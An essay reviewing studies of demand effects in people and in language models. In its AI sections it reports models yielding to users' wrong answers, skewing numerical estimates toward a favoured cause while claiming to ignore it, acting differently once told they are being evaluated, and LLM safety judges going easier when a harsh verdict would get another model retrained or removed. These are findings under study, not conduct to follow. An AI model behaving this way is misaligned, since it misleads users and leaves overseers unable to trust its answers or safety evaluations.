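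They put multiple-choice questions on medicine, economics and business to seven models, 100 times each (50 for GPT-5.4, on a subset of the questions). They summarised the spread of answers as entropy:

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of samples in which the model chose answer a. Entropy is 0 bits if the model always gives the same answer, 1 bit if it splits evenly between two, and 2 bits if it splits evenly between four. In the pushback stage, the model first chose among four options, one of which was correct. The user then offered a fifth option, which was always wrong, and asked the model to choose between that option and its original answer.

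| Model and subject | Switched when certain (H = 0) | Switched when uncertain (H > 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, economics | 7.0% | 77.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, economics | 20.0% | 60.6% |
| GPT-5.4, business | 13.9% | 29.9% |
| GPT-5.4, medical diagnosis | 16.6% | 18.1% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, economics | 5.6% | 12.4% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, medical treatment | 10.9% | 11.0% |
| Average of seven models, economics | 10.1% | 37.6% |
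| Average of seven models, medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% |

Switching was more common under uncertainty for nearly every combination of model and subject, but the size of the difference varied greatly. The largest increase was Llama's on economics. Olmo's rate doubled on economics but barely changed on treatment or business questions.

The table does not establish claim 2, because a suggestion with the same effect in log-odds at every level of uncertainty would produce the same pattern. Suppose a model prefers its own answer to the new option by 4 in log-odds when it is certain and by 1 when it is uncertain. Without a suggestion, it would pick the new option 2 per cent of the time when certain and 27 per cent when uncertain. If the user's suggestion adds 2 in log-odds to the new option in both cases, the rates become 12 and 73 per cent, which is not far from Llama's 7 and 77. In this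 example, the uncertain model switches more often only because it starts closer to switching. Testing whether the suggestion also affects it more strongly requires comparing the same choice with and without the suggestion at each level of uncertainty.

Guo and colleagues do compare two frames in this way in part of the study, where they also attributed the suggestion to an expert source, which for economics questions was a panel of senior economists. In Mistral 3.2 24B and Qwen 2.5 32B, this raised the rate of switching under certainty without making it rise more steeply with entropy, which looks more like a uniform shift than a selective one. In GPT-5.4, it changed only how steeply the rate rose with entropy. In Olmo, it changed both. GPT-5.4's behavior therefore matched claim 2, while Mistral's and Qwen's did not. However, these results are descriptions of fitted curves, not formal tests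 of an interaction in log-odds.

The study's measure of certainty also has limits. A hundred identical answers could come from a model that would answer differently 3 per cent of the time, or from one that is always wrong. Guo and colleagues treat all switching at zero entropy, when answers are identical, as pure sycophancy and compare it to normative influence. Averaged over the seven models, this switching ranged from 10 per cent of questions in economics to 29 per cent in diagnosis. But a model that consistently gives a wrong answer may have little support for it when challenged, and could switch for reasons unrelated to pleasing anyone.

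*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on this point because it sorted questions by whether a model could solve them. The study tested eight models, with extended reasoning switched off, on 200 items and 13 styles of pressure. Users pushed a particular answer three turns in a row. A reasoning item counted as solvable for a model if the model answered it correctly before any pressure in at least 80 per cent of its other conversations, and as unsolvable if it did so in no more than 20 per cent. On the harder logic puzzles, models ended up endorsing the user's wrong answer in 3.5 per cent of conversations about solvable items and 35.5 per cent of conversations about unsolvable ones.

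That 3.5 per cent is far below the rate of switching that MUSE recorded in cases it classed as certain. The gap may arise because the two studies used different models and questions, or because MUSE counts consistent errors as certainty. The answer format could also explain it, since MUSE required a single letter, whereas the models in the puzzle study wrote full replies and often quoted the clue that contradicted the user.

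The puzzles also came in matched pairs that had the same text and clues and differed only in the question. Changing the question changed the smallest number of clues needed to refute the user's answer, which a computer program had worked out in advance. Models adopted the wrong answer in 6.4 per cent of conversations when one clue was enough to refute it, and in 48.0 per cent when it took 12 or 16. On plain facts the figure was 1.3 per cent.

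Two of the models repeated the exercise at maximum reasoning effort. Claude Sonnet 5 solved all of the harder puzzles it completed, and GPT-5.6 Luna solved 98.1 per cent. Their rates of adopting the wrong answer on those puzzles fell to zero, from 19.2 and 12.5 per cent respectively. Since the questions and the pressure were the same, this is good evidence that the models had adopted the wrong answer because they could not check it. As in MUSE, though, a model that has proved its answer is very unlikely to switch to begin with, so the result is also compatible with the pressure having the same strength whether or not the model can check.

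Doubt about facts does not explain everything that Yang and colleagues found. Models endorsed the user's position on personal choices in 77.0 per cent of conversations, more than on any puzzle. A user's preference is some evidence of what would suit them, but it is hard to believe that it is strong enough evidence to justify agreeing this often. Models also do not always agree with the user when an answer cannot be checked. They endorsed the user's exact figure for an unknowable quantity in only 8.0 per cent of conversations and the user's side of a contested policy in 13.1 per cent. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to training, which discourages models from inventing figures or taking political sides but not from approving someone's life plans.

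In both studies the user names an answer, but a stated purpose usually doesn't include one, so a respondent has to guess which answer the purpose favours before using it to choose a reply. An unsure respondent may therefore be receptive to an audit line without shifting its answers in a consistent direction, because it guesses differently from one reply to the next.

### The purpose as a motive

A respondent that is not looking for information may still prefer one answer because it makes the respondent look careful, kind or competent. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argued that people who want to reach a conclusion do so only if they can construct a justification that would persuade a neutral observer. Hsee (1996) used the term *elastic justification* for cases where the relevant considerations are vague enough that people can interpret them to support a choice driven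 by something that should not count. Schweitzer and Hsee (2002), in *Stretching the Truth*, applied the idea to people with a motive to misreport private information, and found that they distorted it more when it was uncertain than when it was definite.

In the labelling task, the respondent would first guess that auditors approve of vigilance, which makes "unsafe" the attractive label, and would then look for a reason to use it. The respondent could call the lock reply unsafe because the door may not be the user's, but would find no such reason to reject advice to keep bleach in its own bottle, and would reluctantly mark it safe.

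This account relies mainly on the respondent's need for a reason. Suppose that in a share b of cases the respondent answers "unsafe" whatever it thinks of the reply, and otherwise answers as it would have anyway. The rate of "unsafe" answers then rises from p to b + (1 − b)p. If b is 0.2, the rate rises from 50 to 60 per cent for the lock reply, but from 1 to almost 21 per cent for the bleach reply. Without the need for a reason, the motive would therefore shift the rate for the clear-cut reply twice as far as for the ambiguous one, even in percentage points. Claim 2 follows only if b is much smaller where the respondent can find no excuse.

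Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found language models doing something very similar. They asked models for the most accurate estimate they could give of quantities such as the total number of black spots on all living giraffes. The user then mentioned a bet with a friend, under which a donation would go to a good cause if the estimate exceeded a threshold and to a bad one otherwise. Half of the prompts reversed the two causes.

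The threshold was the median of the model's own answers to the same question without the bet, so an impartial model's answers would fall on the good side half the time. This makes every question ambiguous by design. Answers from Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell on the good side about 90 per cent of the time. Those from GPT-5.6, the least biased of the frontier models, did so 58 per cent of the time.

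The models' reasoning shows how some of them reached their answers. In one example, the good cause would benefit if Claude Opus 4.6 answered below 40 million. It lowered its estimate from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, first by assuming slightly fewer giraffes and then fewer and fewer spots on each. Along the way, it wrote that it was ignoring the bet. Across all nine questions, the gap between Claude Opus 4.7's typical estimates for the two versions of the bet grew from 8 per cent of the threshold at the start to 24 per cent at the end.

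Claude Opus 4.8 shows even clearer signs of selective effort. When its first estimate was on the good side, its final answer stayed there 92 per cent of the time. When its first estimate was on the bad side, its final answer moved to the good side 48 per cent of the time. Most models also reasoned for longer when their first estimate was on the bad side. People are known to ask for a second opinion when they dislike a conclusion, and stopping once the estimate is agreeable has much the same effect.

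Unlike some models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B openly aimed to exceed the threshold, and its estimates for the two versions differed from the start instead of drifting apart. It still looked for a "factually defensible" number, as elastic justification requires.

Another experiment by Betley and colleagues varies how much room a model has to justify itself, which the bet does not. They asked models to choose at random between two leisure activities for a group of friends, and compared how often a model picked each of 100 activities with how much it had said it liked them. For GPT-5.5 with no tools, the correlation was 0.82. A tool that returned the current time to a millionth of a second should have let it choose at random, since it could decide in advance that an even last digit meant the first option. Instead it often chose the rule after seeing the time, and the correlation only fell to 0.53. A tool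 that flipped a coin left little room for reinterpretation, because heads for the first option is such an obvious rule, and the correlation fell to 0.14.

This is the most direct evidence for the justification account, because the preference stayed the same while the models had less scope to excuse acting on it. However, the models' preferences closely matched what they thought would be good for the users, so some of the bias may have been misplaced helpfulness. That would be a different motive, but the models would still have acted on it in the same way, by finding an excuse.

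Betley and colleagues also repeated the donation bet with a sentence at the start of the prompt telling the model that it was being evaluated and that the prompt was there to test its behavior. The sentence reduced the bias in almost all of the models they tested. For Claude Opus 4.7 at maximum reasoning effort, the bias nearly vanished. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it became negative, so the model landed on the bad side more often than not.

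The sentence disclosing the test's purpose contains no information about giraffes, and the question was already clear. A natural explanation for its effect is that it changed which answer looked good. Helping the charity had been a small kindness, but after the disclosure the admirable thing was to resist an obvious temptation. Gemini's overshoot looks like an attempt to show that it was resisting. The disclosure may also have clarified what the user wanted. A model could reasonably wonder whether someone who mentions a good cause is hoping for a helpful number, and conclude from the disclosure that they are not. By comparison, adding "Don't give a biased answer" to the prompt reduced the bias in Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 but had little effect on Opus 4.7.

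The experiment shows that announcing a test can greatly change answers to ambiguous questions. Because it included no clear-cut questions, it can't establish that the announcement affects ambiguous ones more. A companion set of questions with well-known answers, such as the number of legs on ten giraffes, would have allowed that comparison. A model would presumably answer 40 with or without the bet, and with or without the note.

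### Predictions that separate the two accounts

If a stated purpose affects answers by telling respondents what the question means, clarifying the question should weaken that effect. If the instructions define "unsafe" as dangerous in anyone's hands, then w is close to 1 in both frames and respondents no longer need the audit line to interpret the word. The lock reply's rate should rise under the neutral frame, and the difference between frames should shrink. Clarification would have less effect on a respondent with a motive, as the donation bet suggests. Confusion about what counts as a spot on a giraffe could not explain a 90 per cent success rate for charity.

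If a stated purpose affects answers by giving the respondent a motive, making the answers checkable should weaken that effect. For example, an experimenter could ask the respondent to quote the sentence in the reply that justifies each label, and have a reviewer compare the two. The respondent would still have to decide what "unsafe" means, so a purpose that helps with that decision should keep its influence.

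| Change made under both frames | If the purpose supplies a meaning | If the purpose supplies a motive |
|---|---|---|
| Define the disputed term | Effect of disclosure shrinks | Effect mostly remains |
| Check each answer against a stated reason | Effect mostly remains | Effect of disclosure shrinks |

In practice the two changes overlap. A precise definition also leaves fewer excuses, so it may weaken a motive somewhat. If the experimenter makes answers checkable by giving the respondent better tools or more time, the respondent will be less unsure of the right answer and have less need for any hints, as happened when Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna could reason at length about the puzzles. Reviewing the answers afterward avoids that problem because it gives the respondent no new knowledge, but it raises the stakes, so the experimenter must also do it under the neutral frame.

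A stronger test would use a setup in which the two accounts predict opposite results. Suppose the experimenter tells labellers that the replies will appear on a public website, and that labellers who mark few of them unsafe will earn a bonus. The public website suggests the strict reading, on which the lock reply is unsafe because anyone might find it. The bonus gives labellers a reason to choose "safe". Labellers who are mainly trying to understand the question should mark the lock reply unsafe more often than under the neutral frame, and labellers who are mainly looking for an excuse should mark it unsafe less often.

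## What happened when psychologists told participants the purpose

A stated purpose can give people a meaning or an excuse, but it changes their answers only if they want to act on it. Orne, whose 1962 paper made demand characteristics a standard worry in psychology, believed that most volunteers want to help. He had seen people persist with boring and unpleasant tasks, and in later work with Frederick Evans he saw them persist with apparently dangerous ones. He concluded that they trusted the experimenter to have a good reason. Orne's "good subject" works out the hypothesis and tries to confirm it. The hypothesis is often easy to guess. Corneille and Lush's *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article* quotes him on studies that give the same test before and after a treatment: "even the dullest college student is aware that some change is expected".

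Some participants resist confirming the hypothesis, especially when it reflects badly on them. Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, cite a study in which habitual players of violent video games played down their aggression when they believed that the researchers wanted to link the games to aggression. Other participants mainly want to look good, whether or not that confirms the hypothesis, and some do not care what the researcher hopes to find.

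Suppose the experimenter in the labelling task says that careful labellers mark about half of the replies unsafe. A helpful labeller who had been marking fewer would start calling the lock reply unsafe, while a resistant one would deliberately call it safe. If the two kinds are equally common, the average rate stays the same even though nearly everyone has changed their answers.

Nichols and Maner (2008) tested Orne's idea directly in *The good-subject effect*. Before the study began, a confederate (someone secretly working for the experimenters) told 100 participants what it was supposedly trying to show. The participants then did a laboratory task and tended to give answers that confirmed this hypothesis. The tendency depended on their attitudes to the experiment and the experimenter. Corneille and Lush note that people who scored higher on social desirability, the wish to make a good impression,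 were less likely to confirm the hypothesis. The wish to help the researcher can therefore conflict with the wish to look good.

In interviews afterwards, no participant admitted knowing the hypothesis. Researchers who rely on such interviews to find out who knew the purpose would have classed everyone as naive.

### How large the average effect is

In *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, Coles and colleagues combined 252 effects from 52 studies that deliberately varied explicit cues about the hypothesis. On average, the cues moved answers towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations (Hedges' g, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31).

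For yes-or-no items, a common conversion multiplies an effect in standard deviations by π/√3, or about 1.81, to give log-odds. A g of 0.21 becomes 0.38 in log-odds. That would raise the frequency of an answer from 50 to 59 per cent, but from 96 per cent only to about 97.

The true effects varied a lot around the average, with a standard deviation of 0.28 between studies and 0.18 within the same study. Based on the prediction interval, the effect in a comparable new study should usually fall between −0.46, a moderate shift away from the hypothesis, and 0.89, a strong shift towards it. If the true effects follow a normal curve with this average and spread, about a quarter of them are below zero.

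Woodley and colleagues report two patterns from the meta-analysis that might explain some of the variation. Cues had larger effects when each participant received only one than when the same participants received several, and larger effects in person than online. Both patterns concern how researchers ran the study, not how close the decision was, so ambiguity might account for much of the variation or for none of it.

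### Making the pressure worse on purpose

A researcher who suspects that participants have guessed the hypothesis usually can't see how far the guess has moved their answers. de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, propose to find out by adding pressure in both directions. The researcher tells one group to expect high answers and another to expect low ones. The method assumes that people tend to comply, and that the added cue is stronger than any hint already in the experiment. If so, the answer that people would give under no pressure, a, lies between the averages of the two groups:

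a⁻ ≤ a ≤ a⁺

The same reasoning puts limits on a treatment effect, the difference between an experiment's treatment group (1) and its control group (0). The lowest value it could have comes from pushing the treatment group down and the control group up, and the highest comes from doing the reverse:

a₁⁻ − a₀⁺ ≤ a₁ − a₀ ≤ a₁⁺ − a₀⁻

De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth tested two kinds of cue on about 19,000 online participants across eleven standard economics tasks, including choices about risk, games in which people share money, and a task that requires effort. In the weak cue, the researchers said they expected people who saw these instructions to give, work or invest more (or less) than they normally would. In the strong cue, they told participants that "You will do us a favor" if you do so.

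| Cue | Average gap between the two groups | Range across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Weak: states what the researchers expect | 0.13 standard deviations | about 0 to 0.29 |
| Strong: asks for a favour | 0.6 standard deviations | 0.23 to 1.06 |

For most tasks, the gap under the weak cue did not differ significantly from zero. It was smallest when participants worked without pay and largest when they decided how much money to return to a partner who had trusted them with it.

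The weak cue reveals the result the researchers expect, and the strong cue adds a request, which makes it closer to an instruction. Neither strictly discloses a purpose. The jump from 0.13 to 0.6 shows that people could shift their answers when asked, but knowing what the researchers expected was mostly not enough to make them do it.

Compliance was also more common than resistance. When participants did a task twice, once with a cue and once without, only about 5 per cent moved against the cue, according to a summary on a World Bank blog. According to the same post, the results may not apply far outside such tasks, because the participants were dividing a dollar with a stranger and would never deal with the researchers again. Someone who has received a large grant from an aid programme and suspects an honest answer might end it has a much stronger reason to adjust their answers.

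Even the strong cue does not always work. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) tested whether a dishonest researcher could use it to change an experiment's conclusion by pushing the two sides of a comparison in opposite directions. One of their tests used the finding that people usually overpay for a small chance of a prize and underpay for a large one. In a laboratory sample of 236 undergraduates, those asked to offer less still overpaid for the small chance, offering $1.74 for a one-in-ten chance of $10, which is worth $1 on average. Those asked to offer more still underpaid for the large chance, offering $6.11 for a nine-in-ten chance, which is worth $9.

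Across four such comparisons, in the laboratory and in two online samples, opposing cues never removed or reversed an expected difference. In the one comparison where no difference was expected, they produced a false one in the larger online samples. The same kind of request had moved answers much further in the earlier study, so a cue's strength seems to depend heavily on the task.

### How a null result can hide a shift

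In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, the political scientists Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five well-known designs with more than 12,000 online respondents and told randomly chosen respondents what each experiment was meant to show. In one experiment, people read an article about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally, and some read a version that stressed free speech. In another, people said whether the United States should attack a country that was developing nuclear weapons, and only some read that the country was a democracy.

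Disclosure did not help to confirm any of the hypotheses. In the first two surveys, an explicit statement of the hypothesis raised the share of respondents who could later pick it out by 10 to 22 percentage points, so the lack of effect was not simply because nobody noticed the disclosure. However, many respondents still failed to pick out the hypothesis, and it couldn't have affected their answers if they hadn't taken it in.

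Mummolo and Peterson then offered some respondents a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. Among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, the effect of calling the country a democracy grew by 14 percentage points. In a similar experiment on welfare, it grew by five points, which was borderline significant. The bonus made no detectable difference in samples from the survey company Qualtrics, whose respondents seemed to pay less attention.

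These results are reassuring for a researcher who wants to know whether an experiment's treatment works. They say much less about whether disclosure changed people's answers, because Mummolo and Peterson measured a difference between two differences:

(treatment − control, with disclosure) − (treatment − control, without disclosure)

If disclosure raises both groups' answers by the same amount, the difference between the groups stays the same. For example, an experiment might test whether labellers judge lock-picking replies more leniently when the user claims to be a locksmith.

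| | No occupation given | User says they are a locksmith | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral frame | 60% unsafe | 40% unsafe | 20 points |
| Audit line added | 70% unsafe | 50% unsafe | 20 points |

The audit line made labellers stricter about both kinds of reply, by ten percentage points or about 0.4 in log-odds. The formula gives zero because the difference between the two kinds did not change.

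Results from the bounding study suggest that, in practice, a shift shared by both groups drops out when they are compared. Strong cues moved behaviour in every task, including the effort task. But when de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth gave the same cue to participants with and without performance pay, every estimate of the effect of pay was within 10 per cent of the ordinary estimate. They suggest using matched cues to reduce bias for this reason.

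Psychologists often treat a shift in responses as harmless if it is the same in every condition. In *Low Hopes, High Expectations*, Klein, Doyen and colleagues (2012) describe demand effects as altering the difference between conditions. They contrast these with influences such as the experimenter's clothes, which they presume affect all conditions alike and so only make results noisier. That is sensible if the difference is what matters. But a tester who wants to know how often a respondent calls a dangerous reply safe needs the rate itself, and a shift that is the same in every condition distorts that rate by its full amount.

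### Comparisons with people who heard nothing

Woodley and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the answers themselves. In three online experiments with 2,252 participants, they told one group that they expected more of a particular response, told a second group that they expected less, and told a control group nothing about their expectations. In the third experiment, they instead told the control group that they expected no change. The participants were experienced survey-takers with very high approval ratings, who should be good at spotting what a researcher wants and may worry about losing pay if they don't provide it.

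The first experiment was a dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide a dollar with another who has no say. The second was a moral dilemma, in which participants imagined being a vet who infects animals with deadly diseases for research that will probably save more animals in the long run, and decided whether to quit.

| Measure | Cue to expect more | No cue | Cue to expect less |
|---|---|---|---|
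| Thought the hypothesis was that people would give a large share | 57% | 14% | 7% |
| Average gift | 35 cents | 32 cents | 31 cents |
| Thought the hypothesis was that people would quit | 85% | 61% | 32% |
| Chose to quit | 58% | 55% | 53% |

The cues greatly changed what participants thought the researchers expected but had no significant effect on what participants did. The dilemma is especially relevant because its baseline rate of 55 per cent makes it an ambiguous item for the group, yet the cues changed that rate by only two or three percentage points.

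This does not rule out an effect, because the confidence interval for the true rate with the cue to quit runs from about 49 to 66 per cent. Woodley and colleagues pooled the three experiments, which narrowed the range for the effect of a positive cue to between −0.05 and 0.13 standard deviations. An effect at the upper end would still move an item at 50 per cent by almost six percentage points.

The third experiment looked for changes in ratings that might cancel out in the average. Participants rated how warmly they felt towards people who shared their politics, then watched images of a politician that flashed for 16 milliseconds, too briefly for most people to recognise. The researchers told different groups that the images would increase warmth, decrease it or leave it unchanged. Average warmth barely changed in any group, but the changes varied more among people who expected a decrease,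 with a standard deviation of 6.6 points compared with 4.4 in the control group. A mixture of people trying to help the researchers and people resisting them would produce that pattern. However, Woodley and colleagues fitted statistical models to look for these two types of participant and did not find them.

Experimental economists are now fairly relaxed about experimenter demand effects. In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) conclude that the potential impact of these effects is limited and that good design can normally deal with them. *Addressing Demand Artifacts in Psychological Research (and Beyond)*, a review, reports support for such distortions in many fields, from clinical psychology to experimental economics, and finds that they generally arise from subtle cues that researchers do not notice.

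Both could be right, since subtle cues may affect participants before researchers add an explicit one. In the moral dilemma, 61 per cent of people who had heard nothing already thought the researchers expected participants to quit.

### Whether unsure people are easier to move

These experiments varied what participants knew about the purpose, but not how sure they were of their answers. Survey researchers have done the reverse. For decades they assumed that a question's wording mainly sways people with weak opinions. Stanley Payne, who wrote a classic guide to survey questions, claimed in 1951 that if people feel strongly "their replies should come out about the same".

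Krosnick and Schuman (1988), in *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects*, tested this in 27 experiments, using national telephone surveys of American adults between 1974 and 1984. Each experiment randomly assigned half the respondents to one version of a question and half to another. The interviewer then asked how certain the respondents were, how strongly they felt or how much the issue mattered to them.

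One question asked whether oil would run out in about 15 years or still be plentiful in 25. People tended to pick whichever option came second. Reversing the order raised the share who answered "used up" from 28.7 to 47.0 per cent among people who were not very certain, and from 7.8 to 16.7 per cent among those who were very certain. The less certain group moved about twice as far in percentage points, but slightly less in log-odds (0.79 against 0.86). Krosnick and Schuman tested the difference on a logarithmic scale and found no sign that certainty mattered. In this real example, claim 1 holds but claim 2 does not.

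The other kinds of wording change had mixed results. The table shows one experiment of each kind, with the published percentages converted to log-odds. A negative figure means that answers moved opposite to the expected direction.

| Question and change | Firm opinions: points | Firm opinions: log-odds | Weaker opinions: points | Weaker opinions: log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil supply: order of options | 8.9 | 0.86 | 18.3 | 0.79 |
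| Abortion: order of two questions | 10.1 | 0.44 | 28.1 | 1.15 |
| Speeches against democracy: "forbid" or "allow" | 17.0 | 1.00 | 18.9 | 0.85 |
| Gun permits: counterargument added | −1.0 | −0.05 | 6.9 | 0.30 |
| Causes of crime: agree/disagree or a choice of two | 16.9 | 0.68 | 9.7 | 0.40 |
| Marijuana penalties: middle option added | 9.5 | 0.91 | 23.2 | 1.26 |

Only the abortion experiment showed a significant difference between the two groups, and three repeats did not reproduce it. In those repeats, the order of the questions shifted the answers of certain and uncertain people by similar amounts (15 and 18 percentage points, then 8 and 12, then 25 and 22). A second version of the speech experiment clearly contradicted the hypothesis, as answers shifted by 22 points among people with intense opinions and not at all among the rest. Of all 31 tests (some experiments included two measures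 of strength), 15 went in the expected direction and 16 in the opposite one.

The middle option was the exception. In all three experiments that offered one, people with weaker opinions were more likely to choose it, although the difference was at best borderline significant in any single experiment. This makes sense, since "about the same as now" appeals to people without a firm view. If the labelling task had a "can't tell" option, a disclosure that encouraged caution might lead labellers to choose it mainly for replies they found difficult.

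Unsure people did not generally move further than certain people, even in percentage points. This is consistent with the S-shaped curve, which depends on the baseline rate, because people who are certain often disagree with each other. Very certain people were almost unanimous about oil, so their answers had little room to move. They were divided on abortion, with 58 to 68 per cent in favour, so their answers had plenty of room to move.

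Division within the group does not fully explain the result, though. A shift of 1 in log-odds would move a person who gives the same answer 98 per cent of the time by at most about three points. If everyone who claimed to be certain were that consistent, the same shift could not move the group by 25 points, however divided its members were. Either many people who say they are certain would answer differently on another day, or the wording had a very strong effect on them, perhaps by changing what the question seemed to be about. In either case, stated certainty is a poor substitute for a measured baseline rate. The interviewers also asked about certainty only after the respondents had answered, so the wording could have affected who counted as certain.

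Bassili and Krosnick (2000), in *Do Strength-Related Attitude Properties Determine Susceptibility to Response Effects?*, added further measures, including how long people took to answer and how extreme their opinions were, and also found no simple rule. None of these studies disclosed a purpose to participants, so they bear on claim 2 only by analogy. But they weaken the general assumption behind it, that people who feel unsure are more sensitive to a question's context.

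### Items whose purpose is already obvious

Some items on personality tests reveal what they measure. "I often lose my temper", for example, plainly concerns anger. Psychologists call such an item *obvious*, and call an item *subtle* if most people could not guess which trait it counts towards. Researchers have long studied this distinction in the MMPI, a questionnaire of several hundred true-or-false statements that clinicians use to assess mental disorders. When people are asked to fake a good or bad result on it, their scores on obvious items generally shift in the intended direction, while their scores on subtle items shift less or even in the opposite direction.

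The pattern illustrates that respondents need to see how a question relates to a test's purpose in order to use a disclosure, although an instruction to fake is not itself a disclosure. A job applicant who learns that a test measures self-control can see which answer to give about losing their temper. Knowing this doesn't help with a statement about taste in music that happens to predict self-control, unless the applicant can guess the connection.

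Obviousness is separate from ambiguity. The item would be equally obvious whether an applicant lost their temper about half the time when provoked or almost never.

| | Answer varies under the neutral frame | Answer almost always the same |
|---|---|---|
| Trait is obvious | Easy to see the favoured answer, and easy to give it | Easy to see the favoured answer, but giving it may mean lying |
| Trait is subtle | Room to move, but no clear direction | Little room and no clear direction |

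Disclosure could have its largest effect on items between these extremes, where applicants would not guess which trait is being measured but can see the favoured answer once told. On the most obvious items, they may already give that answer without disclosure. An experimenter who compares ambiguous and clear-cut items without matching them for obviousness could therefore mistake an effect of obviousness for an effect of ambiguity.

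### The missing experiment

None of these studies varied both whether participants knew the purpose and how ambiguous the items were. The disclosure experiments used only a few tasks and did not sort them by baseline rate. The attitude surveys sorted people by certainty but did not disclose the purpose. The eyewitness experiment by Baron and colleagues came closest, but it did not test a stated purpose on its own.

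Comparing results across studies can't show whether disclosure affects ambiguous items more than clear ones, partly because most studies report effects in standard deviations. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no answer is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a yes, so a small shift of d in log-odds appears as d√(p(1 − p)) standard deviations. That is 0.5d for an ambiguous item at 50 per cent but only about 0.2d for a clear one at 96 per cent. The effect would therefore look about two and a half times as large on the ambiguous item even if disclosure shifted the log-odds of both equally.

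With a modest extension, Woodley and colleagues' design could test the same cue on two clear cases as well as an ambiguous one. Besides the vet who might save more animals than they harm, participants could judge one whose experiments are cruel and useless, and another whose research saves thousands of animals and harms none. Nearly everyone would presumably quit the cruel job and keep the harmless one. However, with about 250 people in each group, a shift of 0.38 in log-odds would change only three or four people's answers on an item where 96 per cent choose the same response, so the experiment would need far more participants than the original.

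## What happened when language models were told, on clear and on ambiguous items

Researchers can more easily disclose a test's purpose on both clear and ambiguous items with language models than with people, and one study comes close to doing this. In *Context Over Content*, which is separate from Gupta and Tanwisuth's study, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked three models to judge whether AI-written replies were safe, much as in the labelling task. They varied only what they told the models about the purpose of the verdicts.

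### Fixed replies under four system prompts

The 1,520 replies answer 150 questions from HarmBench (harmful requests), 150 from WildGuard (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) and 80 from MT-Bench (ordinary questions that test general quality). Each question has one reply in each of four tiers.

| Tier (name in the study) | What the replies are like | Verdict the designers wanted |
|---|---|---|
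| Safe ("Correct") | Helpful and within policy, such as a warning never to store bleach with ammonia | Safe |
| Borderline ("Incorrect") | Subtly harmful or misleading, such as an accurate account of the same reaction without the warnings | Unsafe, though a lenient judge could defend "safe" |
| Refusals ("Refusal") | A stock refusal | Safe |
| Harmful ("Jailbroken") | Overtly harmful text from existing datasets | Unsafe |

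The neutral frame's system prompt described the judge only as a helpful AI assistant. The other three frames added a short note. The retraining frame described a safety monitoring programme in which models with consistently low scores would have to be retrained. The decommissioning frame described a critical safety audit that would permanently remove low scorers from service. According to the deployment frame, models with high safety scores would be released to millions of users.

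Each note discloses both a purpose and a consequence for the model that wrote the replies, not for the judge. The notes also mention safety, so the experiment can't show which part of a note had an effect.

The judges were Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. All three are open-weight models released in 2024 or early 2025, so they are well behind today's best models. Each judge was to read every reply under every frame, which required 18,240 verdicts.

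### Borderline replies moved furthest in percentage points

Under the neutral frame, the judges called these shares of the HarmBench replies unsafe:

| Judge | Safe | Borderline | Harmful | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.0% | 38.7% | 96.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.4% | 33.1% | 73.5% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.0% | 38.7% | 86.7% | 0.7% |

The notes mostly made the judges more lenient on these replies. Averaged over the three judges and the three notes, the share of "unsafe" verdicts fell by 5.9 percentage points for borderline replies, 2.0 for safe replies and 2.2 for harmful ones. The largest drop, from 33.1 to 23.3 per cent, was for DeepSeek-R1 on borderline replies under the deployment frame.

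Gupta and colleagues conclude that context most easily changes verdicts on borderline replies, because judges are least confident about them. They say that this tier "consistently" moved most, which is a little strong. Across HarmBench and WildGuard, the borderline tier moved furthest in 12 of the 18 combinations of judge, question set and note, and tied for first in two. The results still support claim 1.

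The support comes mainly from HarmBench. On WildGuard, the average change was a drop of 1.3 points for borderline replies and less than one point for every other tier. Qwen2.5-72B called 41.3 per cent of the borderline WildGuard replies unsafe under the neutral frame, close to its rate on HarmBench, which left room for the rate to rise or fall. But the retraining note left it unchanged, and the other two notes raised it by only two points.

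Gupta and colleagues also report that 58 of 72 results on these two question sets moved towards leniency, which would be very unlikely by chance. Their count includes results that did not change, and the full tables show 46 decreases, 10 results with no change and 16 increases. Shifts towards leniency are still more common, but the 72 results are not independent, because each judge's three notes share the same replies and baseline verdicts.

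They had expected the deployment note to make judges stricter, because it promised a reward for high scores, whereas the other notes threatened a penalty for low ones. It didn't, and they suggest this is because models have learned to avoid conflict whenever the stakes seem high. A simpler explanation may be that judges were lenient in order to help the judged model, since under all three notes a "safe" verdict lets it escape retraining, stay in service or reach more users. Testing this would have required a note under which an "unsafe" verdict helped the judged model.

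Gupta and colleagues also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for signs that it had noticed the notes, using keywords such as "retrain" and "millions of users". They report no matches in 4,560 judgments and conclude that the notes worked without leaving a trace in the reasoning. The complete lack of matches is suspicious and may mean that the search failed. The keywords also include ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which should appear occasionally in thousands of discussions of harmful requests, whatever the frame.

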